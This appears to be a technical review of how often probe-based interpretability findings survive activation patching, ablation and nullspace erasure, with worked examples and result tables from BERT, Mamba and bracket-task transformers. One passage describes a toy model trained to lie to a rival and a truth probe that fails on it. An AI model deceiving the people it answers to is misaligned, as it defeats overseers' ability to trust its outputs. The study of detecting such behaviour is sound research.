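# How Often Correlational Interpretability Findings Survive Activation Patching and Ablation

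## Correlational findings, causal tests and what it means to survive

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of this work begins with a correlation. A researcher runs the network on many inputs and notices that some internal quantity rises and falls with a concept or behaviour. For example, one number might be high whenever the text is in French, or a certain pattern might appear whenever the model is about to refuse a request. A correlational finding like this comes from observing the network without changing it. In a causal test, the researcher changes the internal quantity and checks whether the output changes as the finding would predict.

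A large network computes many quantities, and some that track a concept well may play no part in the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. Similarly, a speedometer needle tracks a car's speed almost perfectly, but bending the needle doesn't change the speed. The share of correlational findings that pass a causal test varies with the method that produced them, the test used and, more than one might expect, how people count the results.

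### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). An *activation* is any number or list of numbers that the network computes for a given input, unlike the weights, which are the same for every input.

Each token's vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the *residual stream*. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have written into it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer's work as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

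$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention in that layer adds its output. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can replace or remove one component's contribution without changing the other terms already in the sum.

An *attention head* moves information between token positions. At each position it computes a set of weights over the tokens so far, then copies information from the heavily weighted tokens into the current position's stream. A layer has several heads, which work in parallel, and an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. The MLP expands the vector into a list that is typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and compresses the result back to the original length. The entries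 of the longer list are the *neurons*. After the last layer, the network turns the stream into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit has the highest predicted probability of coming next.

A single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. The residual stream also has no natural axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate it, along with every matrix that reads or writes it, and the model would behave identically. So researchers also look for *directions*, which are weighted combinations of many numbers. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) sort the field by the unit on which researchers intervene (a neuron, a head, a whole layer, a direction) and note that finding a direction takes some outside tool. One such tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second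 network that learns to reconstruct an activation as the sum of a few active parts drawn from a large set of directions, called its *features*. Mueller and colleagues class SAEs as correlational. SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations accurately, so they can learn a feature without anyone checking how it affects the output.

### Finding a correlation

The most common correlational method is the *probe*, a small classifier or regression trained on a network's activations. To find out whether a layer contains information about a verb's tense, a researcher runs the network on sentences of known tense, saves the layer's activations, trains a probe to predict tense from them, and measures its accuracy on new sentences. If the probe is more accurate than chance, tense is *decodable* from that layer.

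Decodability is a weaker result than it sounds. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the reasons. Probes read a surprising amount even from networks with random weights, so an accuracy of 87.8% means little until one has a baseline to set it against. A flexible probe can also memorise its training data. Hewitt and Liang's remedy was the control task: give the words random labels, train the same probe on those, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. They named the difference selectivity, and found that linear probes tend to have more of it than nonlinear ones. A further experiment that Belinkov describes, by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, bears most directly on the question of use. They trained networks on data in which every example had the same value for some property, so that the property could not help with the task. Probes could learn to read it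 anyway. (Nor does a failed probe prove absence, since the information may sit there in a form too tangled for that probe.)

Researchers usually start explaining a neuron by looking at its *top-activating examples*. They run a large body of text through the network, rank the sentences by how strongly they activate the neuron, and look for a common theme among the top ones. Those sentences do share the theme, but it may not describe the neuron, because the list depends on the text used and omits the neuron's weaker responses. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) documents this problem in BERT, an early transformer, where neurons that seemed to encode one simple concept on one dataset showed different patterns on another.

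Attention heads are easier to inspect, since their attention weights show which tokens attend to which. A head that consistently links verbs to their subjects is an obvious candidate for handling grammar. But its attention pattern shows only which tokens it copies from, not what it copies. Elhage and colleagues show that the two are separate by factoring a head's arithmetic into two independent parts. The pattern also doesn't show whether any later layer uses the head's output.

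*Similarity measures* work on whole sets of inputs. Representational similarity analysis measures how alike the network's activations are for every pair of sentences, measures how alike the same sentences are by some outside standard such as their syntax trees, and checks whether the two sets of scores agree. Because this requires no trained probe, Belinkov considers it a way to avoid some of the concerns about what the probe itself has learned. The result is still a correlation, and a fairly global one that does little to identify which part of the activation accounts for the resemblance.

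*Gradient attribution* comes closest to a causal test without being one. The gradient is the rate at which the output would change if an activation changed very slightly. Multiplying it by the difference between the activation's values on two inputs gives an estimate of what swapping those values would do. Northeastern University's *Week 5* course notes on causal localisation present the method as a substitute for swapping activations one at a time that needs less compute. Barez and colleagues describe a version that scores every connection in a network from two forward runs and one backward run. The estimate can be wrong because it assumes the output keeps changing at the same rate. If the gradient is 0.5 logits per unit and the activation differs by 4 units between the two inputs, the estimate is 2 logits. But if a later layer stops responding after the first unit, the true effect is only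 0.5 logits.

### Activation patching

The standard causal test is *activation patching*, which copies an activation from one run of the network into another. It needs two very similar prompts with different correct answers. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses landmarks as its running example.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations. The model favours "Paris".
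2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The model favours "Rome".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place (the output of one head, say) overwrite the activation with the saved one from the clean run. Let everything downstream compute as usual.

If the third run shifts towards "Paris", the patched activation carries something that affects the choice between the two cities. Researchers then repeat this run for activations at different layers, positions and components to map which ones affect the choice.

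To put a number on the shift, take the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" in each of the three runs and compute

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 1.8 in the patched run. The patch raised the logit difference by 1.8 − (−1.0) = 2.8, and the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 3.0 − (−1.0) = 4.0, so recovery is 2.8 / 4.0 = 0.7. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour.

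The score can fall outside that range if a patch overshoots or pushes in the wrong direction, and Barez and colleagues warn that the ratio can become enormous when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ. If the model gets the clean prompt wrong, the denominator can also turn negative, and a patch can then score higher by making the model more wrong. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) fixes this by taking the denominator's absolute value.

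Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue that the logit difference gives each component roughly the credit it is due, because components add to the residual stream and the logit difference is close to a linear function of the stream. Probability is easier to understand but less suitable, because a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability of the answer by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference can also mislead. A patch that damages the model so badly that it no longer prefers either city brings the difference to 0. With the numbers above, that scores (0 + 1.0) / 4.0 = 0.25, as if the patch had recovered a quarter of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the two logits separately to catch this.

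The choice of prompts also determines what the experiment can detect, since patching traces only the difference between them. For example, pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" will find the parts of the model that process the landmark. Pairing it with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" will instead find where the model represents the language. The model may well recall the fact with the same components in both languages, in which case patching won't detect them.

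### Other interventions

In *denoising*, researchers patch activations from the clean run into the corrupted run and look for patches that restore the behaviour. In *noising*, they patch activations from the corrupted run into the clean run and look for patches that break the behaviour. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same component.

*Ablation* removes an activation's information by replacing the activation, and its varieties differ in the replacement they use. *Zero ablation* uses zeros, which is simple but a little arbitrary, because zero has no special meaning for most activations and may be a value the network never produces. *Mean ablation* uses the activation's average over a dataset, which removes whatever was specific to the input but keeps the typical level. *Resample ablation* uses the activation from another input, so noising is a resample ablation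 in which the researcher chooses that input carefully. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), an earlier review, favours resampling on the grounds that it disturbs the network's ordinary range of activations least.

All of these overwrite a component wholesale. *Direction removal* is narrower. Given an activation $h$ and a direction $w$, perhaps one that a probe supplied, it subtracts only the part of $h$ that lies along $w$:

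$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If $h$ is (3, 4) and $w$ is (1, 0), projecting $w$ out of $h$ gives (0, 4). A linear probe that reads only along $w$ then gives the same output for every input. *Erasure* repeats this projection with newly trained probes until no probe of the stated kind can recover the variable.

*Steering* adds a chosen direction $v$ instead of removing it, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The researcher checks whether the behaviour shifts the expected way as $\alpha$ grows.

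### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is *necessary* for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour fail. It is *sufficient* if supplying it restores or produces the behaviour. Ablation and noising test necessity, while denoising and steering test sufficiency. Neither property implies the other.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". (A *circuit* is a set of connected components that produces a behaviour.) An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the logit for "Prize". Noising shows that both input words, the head and the neuron are all necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head's output has no effect because "Peace" is still missing from the corrupted prompt, but restoring the neuron's clean activation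 works because it already reflects everything upstream.

That last point limits what "sufficient" means here, because the neuron was enough only when the head had already done its work in the clean run. Barez and colleagues define a stricter sufficiency score, which keeps the candidate components as they are, replaces every activation outside them with reference values, and measures the fraction of the original performance that remains. Their necessity score replaces the candidates instead and measures the fraction lost. For both scores, they call for a comparison with the same number of randomly chosen components, since breaking any sizeable piece of a network will hurt something.

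Even a finding that clearly passes a causal test supports a narrower claim than researchers sometimes make. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use refusal as an example. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, researchers can say that refusal is decodable there. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they can say that intervening at that layer affects refusal on the prompts tested. They can't yet say that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that it will hold up against a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards). There may be another mechanism that nobody has looked for.

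### Counting survivors

A finding *survives* a causal test if the intervention changes behaviour in the predicted way, and by more than a matched control does. The *survival rate* is the share of correlational findings of a specified kind that survive a specified test. Calculating it requires choosing a threshold for passing, a control, a unit to count and a method for selecting candidates, and each choice can change the rate substantially.

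In a hypothetical case, a researcher trains probes for 20 concepts, decodes each with better than 90% accuracy, and takes one direction from each probe. The researcher then patches along each direction separately and measures recovery. Four scores lie between 0.5 and 0.8, nine between 0.12 and 0.4, and seven between 0.01 and 0.1. Random directions of the same size almost never recover more than 0.1.

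If a direction has to recover at least half the behaviour, 4 out of 20 pass, a survival rate of 20%. If it only has to beat the random directions, 13 pass, a rate of 65%. The appropriate threshold depends on the claim. Requiring half the behaviour is reasonable for the claim that a direction is the main carrier of the concept, while beating chance is enough for the claim that the network makes some use of it.

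Published work has the same latitude in choosing a criterion. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) scores each patch by the fractional fall in the logit difference and by the fraction of predictions that flip. A patch can substantially reduce the logit difference without flipping any predictions if the original answers led by a wide margin. Zhang and Nanda count an attention head as detected when its effect is at least two standard deviations from the mean across all heads. Because this threshold is relative, Chebyshev's inequality implies that at most a quarter of the heads can reach it, however many of them matter.

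Two experiments can find the same survival rate even when different findings survive. One study applied activation patching to 13 heads from a circuit that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2 small, which works out who received the gift in sentences like "John gave a book to Mary". With probability as the measure, patching detected 6 of the 13 heads whether the prompt was corrupted by swapping names or with random noise, but the two sets of 6 were different. The noise version missed all three of the heads that copy the name into the answer, while the swap detected one of them.

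Leaving out the *matched control* can inflate the survival rate. In the invented case, a researcher who tried no random directions and accepted any positive recovery would report 20 out of 20. The control must also be stricter when there are more candidates. If a candidate passes by beating 95% of random directions, an average of one in 20 useless candidates will pass by luck, and so will about 250 of 5,000 useless neurons. Joshi and colleagues note that researchers in other sciences met this problem long ago when they tested many hypotheses on high-dimensional data.

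The survival rate also depends on the *unit* counted. Suppose the 20 directions came from five models, four from each, and the four strong ones were in four different models. At the stricter pass mark, the rate per direction is still 20%, but 80% of the models contain a survivor. Counting by paper would give a third figure. The unit also matters in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), which studies Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images as well as text. A probe with access to the full activation detects the vision–language distinction at every layer. A probe restricted to a single axis detects it well from layer 0 through layer 15, and intervening along that axis has its largest effect at layer 5. Counting axes gives one finding and one success, while counting layers gives at least sixteen findings. The probe's accuracy did not show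 at which of those layers intervention works best.

Last, the survival rate depends on *selection*, meaning which candidates get tested. If the researcher with 20 directions had first discarded the ten with the lowest gradient attribution, and the four strong ones had all been kept, the stricter rate would have doubled to 40% with no change in the network. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows this effect with real features. It breaks a probe for true and false statements into SAE features and ablates different selections of them. Ablating features chosen partly for how active they are flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times the rate for the features that align best with the probe's direction.

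### From probing to intervention

Researchers did not always ask for causal tests, partly because early networks were small enough to understand without them. Mueller and colleagues begin their history with the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard training algorithm. In that paper, Rumelhart and colleagues inspected every weight and activation of a small network and worked out what each was for. Networks later grew too large for this, and by the early 2010s the popular methods were fast and correlational, such as visualisations and maps of the input features to which a prediction was sensitive.

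Probing took shape around 2015 with studies of what word vectors encode, and Barez and colleagues date its peak to 2016–2019. It grew popular partly because BERT and GPT-2, released in those years, performed far better than their predecessors and nobody could explain why. Using probes, researchers quickly found that the activations contained many properties of the text, such as parts of speech, tense and sentence length. Belinkov observes that early work largely assumed the network used what the probes found.

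Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, argued that a representation may hold information by coincidence, and borrowed an alternative method from the statistics of medical trials. They studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. To find the neurons responsible, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, set one neuron to the value it would have had for "man", and measured how much the ratio changed. This is activation patching, though they did not call it that. Mueller and colleagues credit the paper with bringing causal methods to a wider audience in the field.

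By then other groups had begun to intervene on what probes had found. Belinkov compares two of these early studies, whose conclusions seem to conflict but are compatible. In 2018, Giulianelli and co-workers used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations, and the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects. They concluded that probes can identify features the model uses. In 2021, Elazar and co-workers removed properties such as part of speech from a model's activations. Performance did not necessarily drop much, even when probes had detected the property accurately, and they concluded that probes do not always identify features the model uses. The studies also used different measures of success. Elazar's group measured general language modelling, on which Giulianelli's intervention also had only a small effect. The improvement in agreement appeared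 on sentences built to test it.

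## Deleting the information a probe reads

If a network relies on a variable, deleting that variable from its activations should make the network worse at its task. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020; journal version 2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure that later removal studies have copied and criticised. Belinkov compares their study with Giulianelli's. Elazar and colleagues wanted to know which grammatical properties BERT uses when it predicts a word.

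### Amnesic probing

Deleting a variable usually takes more than one projection. *Null It Out* (2020) explains why: several directions can each carry part of the variable, so after researchers project out one classifier's direction, a new classifier can often still beat chance. The paper's solution, which Elazar and colleagues adopted, is a form of erasure called *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP):

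1. Take activations for words whose property is known, and train a linear classifier to predict the property from them. Its weights form a matrix $W_0$ with one row per label.
2. Project every activation onto the nullspace of $W_0$, the set of vectors that $W_0$ maps to zero. This subtracts everything that particular classifier could read.
3. Train a new classifier, $W_1$, on what is left. Project again, and repeat.
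4. Stop when the newest classifier scores within one percentage point of always guessing the commonest label.

Multiplying the projections gives a single matrix,

$$P = P_{N(W_m)} \cdots P_{N(W_1)}\,P_{N(W_0)}$$

and the altered activation is $\tilde{h} = Ph$. In their main experiment, Elazar and colleagues altered the output of BERT's last layer in this way and passed it straight to the layer that predicts words.

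They tested six properties of each word: its part of speech from a coarse set of 12 tags (noun, verb and so on), its part of speech from a finer set of 45, its grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence (its *dependency label*), the type of named entity it belongs to, if any, whether a phrase starts at it, and whether a phrase ends at it. One control removed the same number of random directions. Another gave the correct labels back to the damaged model and retrained the output layer. If accuracy returns, losing the property is enough to account for the damage.

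When the word is visible in the input, BERT normally predicts it correctly 94% of the time. The percentages in the table come from this version of the experiment.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
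| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase start | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Phrase end | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could read all six properties. Four of the six findings survive if the test is whether removing the property does more damage than removing random directions. Removing the phrase boundaries very slightly improved BERT's performance.

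Elazar and colleagues also ran the test with the word masked, as in BERT's training. Accuracy before any removal was then about 57%. Removing dependency labels and removing random directions both left accuracy at 4.67%, so dependency labels no longer pass. The two phrase boundaries now pass, but by only 0.6 and 1.1 percentage points. Five of the six properties pass in total, but comparing only the pass rates of the two tests would hide that the result changed for three properties.

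The drop in accuracy also varied widely between words. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information in the masked version, accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78.0% to 4.3%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In the sentences they inspected, BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". Part of speech seems to matter most for choosing small grammatical words.

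### Probe accuracy as a predictor of behaviour

Elazar and colleagues did not find that the properties a probe reads most accurately are the ones the model depends on most. The dependency probe was the least accurate of the six, but removing its property reduced the model's performance the most. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and performance loss had a magnitude of about 0.09, with a p-value of 0.871.

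This result is weaker than it looks. With six properties, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could only have detected a nearly perfect relation. Raw accuracy is also a poor way to rank the probes. The named-entity probe comes first with 93.5%, but guessing the most common label already gets 86.1%. Ranking the probes by their gain over guessing raises the correlation to about 0.77. The experiment therefore doesn't show that probe accuracy is uninformative, although the phrase boundaries do show that a property can be easy to read even when removing it doesn't hurt the model's performance.

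In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question on a larger scale, but without intervening on the models. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 models to reconstruct a sentence's grammatical tree from the activations. They then tested the same models on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which a model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. If the probes measure knowledge that the models use, models whose trees can be reconstructed more accurately should score higher on BLiMP.

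The probes mostly didn't predict BLiMP scores. The standard tree probe explained about 5% of the variation (p = 0.117), and the other two did no better. Across the benchmark's 13 grammatical phenomena, the correlation was significant only for agreement between words like "himself" and what they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even that result, because a control probe trained on word meanings significantly predicted scores on irregular word forms, which should have been unrelated to it.

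They also checked, for individual sentences in four of the harder tests, whether the probe recovered the one grammatical link that decides the answer. In three of the four tests, for most models, the probe and the model both succeeded or both failed on only 40–60% of sentences. Two unrelated processes that each succeed 70% of the time would agree 58% of the time.

These results don't count towards a survival rate, because nobody changed an activation. All 32 models might depend heavily on the trees that the probes recover and still differ in their BLiMP scores for other reasons. But the results do make it hard to justify using a syntax probe's score as a measure of how well a model handles syntax.

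### Collateral damage

The dependency result in the amnesic experiment is weak evidence that BERT uses dependency labels, because removing random directions did almost as much damage. INLP ran for 18 rounds and removed 738 directions from activations that are only 768 numbers long. The directions overlap, so some of the activation remains. Removing them lowered word prediction accuracy from 94% to 7%, but removing as many random directions, as a control, already lowered it to 12%.

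Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment on three of the properties and compared INLP with two methods that change the activations less. For each label, *mean projection* takes the difference between the average activation of words with that label and the average for all other words, then projects it out. It doesn't require training a classifier. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the neighbours of unrelated words less. *LEACE*, a related method, provably removes all linear information about the property.

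To remove dependency labels, mean projection and LEACE each needed to delete 41 directions, while INLP deleted 779 in the repeat. A newly trained probe then scored 14.3%, compared with 11.4% for guessing. The next table gives word-prediction accuracy after each kind of removal, with the random control in brackets.

| Property | INLP, original | INLP, repeated | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
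| Dependency label | 7.1 (12.3) | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Fine part of speech | 12.3 (56.5) | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Coarse part of speech | 61.9 (89.7) | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

In the repeat, only the third of the three findings survives with INLP, because for the first two properties, removing random directions did more harm than removing the ones INLP identified. All three survive with mean projection or LEACE. The size of the effect changes even more. Removing dependency labels lowered accuracy by 87 percentage points in the original experiment, but by 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, so most of the original drop probably came from damage to other information.

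Giving the correct labels back supports this reading. After mean projection or LEACE, the models all recovered to about 97%, while the INLP model for dependency labels reached only 87%. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran each experiment only once, on one model. Still, the gap between the gentler removals and their controls is large, and the controls stayed close to the intact model's 94%.

### Complete and selective removal

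A good deletion removes all of the target variable and nothing else. Canby, Davies and colleagues call these requirements *completeness* and *selectivity* in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024). They propose measuring both by training separate validation probes on data not used for the intervention, then applying those probes to activations before and after the intervention.

For a removal, completeness is

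$$c = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat{P}, U)$$

where $k$ is the number of values the variable can take, $\hat{P}$ is the validation probe's set of probabilities after the removal, $U$ gives every value equal probability, and $\delta$ is the total variation distance between the two (half the sum of the absolute differences). Suppose the variable is whether a subject is singular or plural, and the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 after the removal. The distance from an even split is 0.4, and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Selectivity measures how little the probabilities for some other variable have changed, on a similar scale from 0 to 1.

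Canby and colleagues tested this on BERT with sentences like "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the verb must agree with "boy". The aim was to change the model's representation of whether the subject was singular or plural without changing the same information about the nearby noun, "keys". At its best setting in the last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. Another removal method scored about the same. Methods that push the activation towards the opposite value scored far higher on completeness, and one of them, built from the same classifiers as INLP, scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. For every method, increasing the strength raised one score and lowered the other.

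More complete interventions also tended to damage verb agreement more. So when a weak removal has no effect, the variable may still be available to the network. Canby and colleagues note, however, that no English sentence has a subject with its number deleted, so the validation probe has to classify activations unlike anything in its training data. This may partly explain the low score of 0.33.

INLP stops when linear classifiers can no longer predict the property, so it can leave behind information that they can't read. Elazar and colleagues used it to remove coarse part of speech from BERT's earlier layers, then trained new probes on the layers above. When they removed it at any of the first seven layers, with the input words visible, the new probes lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The later layers had apparently rebuilt a linear version of the property from traces that INLP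 left behind.

A deletion can't selectively remove one of two variables that always coincide in the data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) builds such a case with a game in which a model should tell an ally the true value of a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. On ally trials, the truth and the required answer are always the same, so a "truth" probe trained only on those trials could be tracking either one.

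In one model that had learned to lie every time, this probe ranked a true 1 above a true 0 in only 0.6% of comparisons on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial got every comparison right from the same activations. Deleting the first probe's direction would therefore not test whether the model uses the truth, even if the deletion worked cleanly.

### Refitting the probe

Many studies skip the repeated projections and project out only the probe's one direction before measuring task performance. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this often leaves the variable as readable as before. Researchers can check for this by training a new probe on the altered activations and seeing whether its accuracy has fallen.

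Jiang trained five types of small network, including transformers, older recurrent networks and Mamba (a newer alternative to the transformer), on three tasks. The networks had to track whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, the result of a series of permutations of three objects, or the nesting depth of a string of brackets. Jiang trained each combination four times, which gave 60 networks. After Jiang removed one direction, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of the accuracy before the removal in 58 of them.

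A small example shows what goes wrong. Let $y$ be 0 or 1, and suppose a layer stores it twice, so that $h = (y, y)$. Let the probe read the first number, which means its direction is (1, 0). Projecting that direction out gives $h' = (0, y)$. The old probe now returns 0 for every input, but a new one can read $y$ perfectly from the second number. What happens to the task depends on which copy the rest of the network reads:

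- If it reads the first copy, it now receives 0 every time. With balanced data, accuracy falls to 50%, and a researcher concludes that the network needs $y$.
- If it reads the second copy, accuracy stays at 100%, and a researcher concludes that the network doesn't use $y$.

Both conclusions are about $y$, but $y$ was available throughout. In the first case, the network depends on one copy of $y$, which is a real causal fact but much narrower than the conclusion. In the second, the network uses $y$ for everything, and the test fails to detect it.

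The example depends on the probe using only one copy. A probe that weighted both equally would have the direction (1, 1), and projecting that out leaves (0, 0), with nothing for a new probe to read. Mean projection would also remove both copies, because the average activation is (1, 1) when $y$ is 1 and (0, 0) when it is 0. So Jiang's result applies to directions taken from a classifier's weights. A single direction chosen in another way may be enough, which is consistent with mean projection needing 41 directions for a property on which INLP used 779. In either case, refitting the probe shows whether the removal worked.

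Removing a single direction can also give a very different result from patching. In a 130-million-parameter Mamba model fine-tuned on parity, projecting out the probe's direction at the last layer lowered relative accuracy by 0.02%, while patching the whole activation one layer earlier recovered 97.5% of the gap between clean and corrupted runs. On nesting depth, the same model's probe was most accurate at the last layer (99.0%), but removing its direction there lowered relative accuracy by 0.7%, compared with 46% four layers earlier.

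Jiang then applied INLP, removing as many as 100 directions from the small networks and 256 from two larger pretrained ones. The measure is relative accuracy lost,

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{clean} - \text{ablated}}{\text{clean} - \text{chance}}$$

so for a parity model that starts at 98%, a loss of 0.71 means falling to about 64%. On parity and permutations, nine of the ten combinations of task and small network lost between 0.78 and 0.98, while removing equally many random directions cost at most 0.04. Removing only the probe's direction from these networks had cost at most 4.9%.

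The larger models were Pythia-160M, a transformer, and the same Mamba. After fine-tuning on parity, they lost 0.71 and 0.89 respectively under erasure, compared with less than 0.03 when random directions were erased. Both figures call for caution because the four training runs varied widely (the standard deviation for Pythia was 0.35) and the erasure was usually incomplete. Across both models, on parity and on nesting depth, erasure brought the probe down to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. On parity, the refitted probes still averaged 54% for Pythia and 64% for Mamba.

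### Nesting depth in two bracket studies

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained two-layer transformers on balanced strings of brackets, where every closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opening bracket. Their main measure, long-distance accuracy, is how often the model predicts the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket is at least 10 positions back.

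They looked for three variables in the networks: the depth at each position (how many brackets are open), the distance between two brackets in the nesting tree, and the identity of the latest unclosed opening bracket. For the basic model, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. The distance probe had larger squared errors than always predicting the average distance would have given. The latest unclosed opening bracket was easy to find because the second layer's attention at a closing bracket went almost entirely to it.

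Removing the probe's depth directions did not lower accuracy in the four harder versions of the task. For distance, Sharma and colleagues removed increasing numbers of directions from an activation of 64 numbers. Removing 2 of the probe's directions lowered long-distance accuracy by 0.000, and removing 8 lowered it by 0.015. Removing as many random directions lowered it by 0.197 and 0.485. At 32 directions, half the activation, the drops were 0.458 for the probe's directions and 0.751 for random ones. Blocking the second layer's attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by 0.967, while blocking a random attention link lowered it by 0.014.

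That last control is weaker than it appears. More than 98% of the attention goes to the right opener, so blocking a random link was unlikely to matter. But a drop of 0.967 removes nearly all long-distance accuracy, and would be large compared with almost any control. The finding also held, less neatly, for simple English sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. Blocking one link reduced accuracy to chance in three out of four models. In the fourth, Sharma and colleagues had to block links in both layers.

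The results for depth and distance are harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues report no refitted probes, so Jiang's objection applies, and one of their side experiments suggests that it matters. A probe could read the opener's identity from the final activation with 100% accuracy, yet removing the probe's direction did far less damage than blocking the attention link. The output layer receives only that final activation and needs the opener's identity to choose the right closing bracket, so the information must have survived the removal. Because removing a probe's direction can leave behind information that the network uses, the lack of an effect for depth is weak evidence that the network doesn't use depth.

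The removals also came late, because the probes read the output of the last layer, after the attention heads have fetched the opener. Even if the network uses depth or distance to direct attention, deleting that information afterwards would have no effect. Sharma and colleagues partly tested this by removing the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that determine where attention goes. Attention to the right opener fell by 0.78 to 0.89, and they conclude that the attention mechanism probably uses this information. They give no random control for this experiment, and they removed between 8 and 32 dimensions, so some of the fall may be due to general damage.

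A more basic reason why depth passes in one study and fails in the other is that the networks had different tasks. Jiang's networks had to output the depth, so it had to affect their computation somewhere. Sharma's had to output the next bracket, and the type of a closing bracket depends on the opening bracket it matches, regardless of depth.

Depth affects what can come next in Sharma's strings. At the maximum depth only a closing bracket is allowed, and at depth zero a closing bracket isn't allowed. Long-distance accuracy doesn't measure whether the networks follow these limits, so they could be using depth to follow them without the experiment detecting it.

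Jiang's large losses are also less surprising because, in the small networks, most of the parity and permutation removals took place at the last of four layers. Normally only a rescaling step and a linear output layer follow. A linear output layer can't do much better than a linear probe at reading the same label, so if the probe fails, the network should fail too.

One Mamba run was an exception. Its refitted probe scored 51.4% on parity, where chance is 50%, but the network lost no accuracy. Perhaps the rescaling made the variable readable again.

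The bracket task is a better test because Jiang could remove bracket depth from the transformer's first layer, with three more layers after it. Removing 32 of that layer's 128 dimensions lowered performance by 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random directions.

Jiang also found direct evidence that the training target determines what a network represents. Jiang trained some transformers to report the type of the latest unclosed opening bracket and others to report the nesting depth, using the same bracket strings for both. At the third layer, a probe for the bracket's type scored 96% on the first group and 54% on the second, with chance at 50%.

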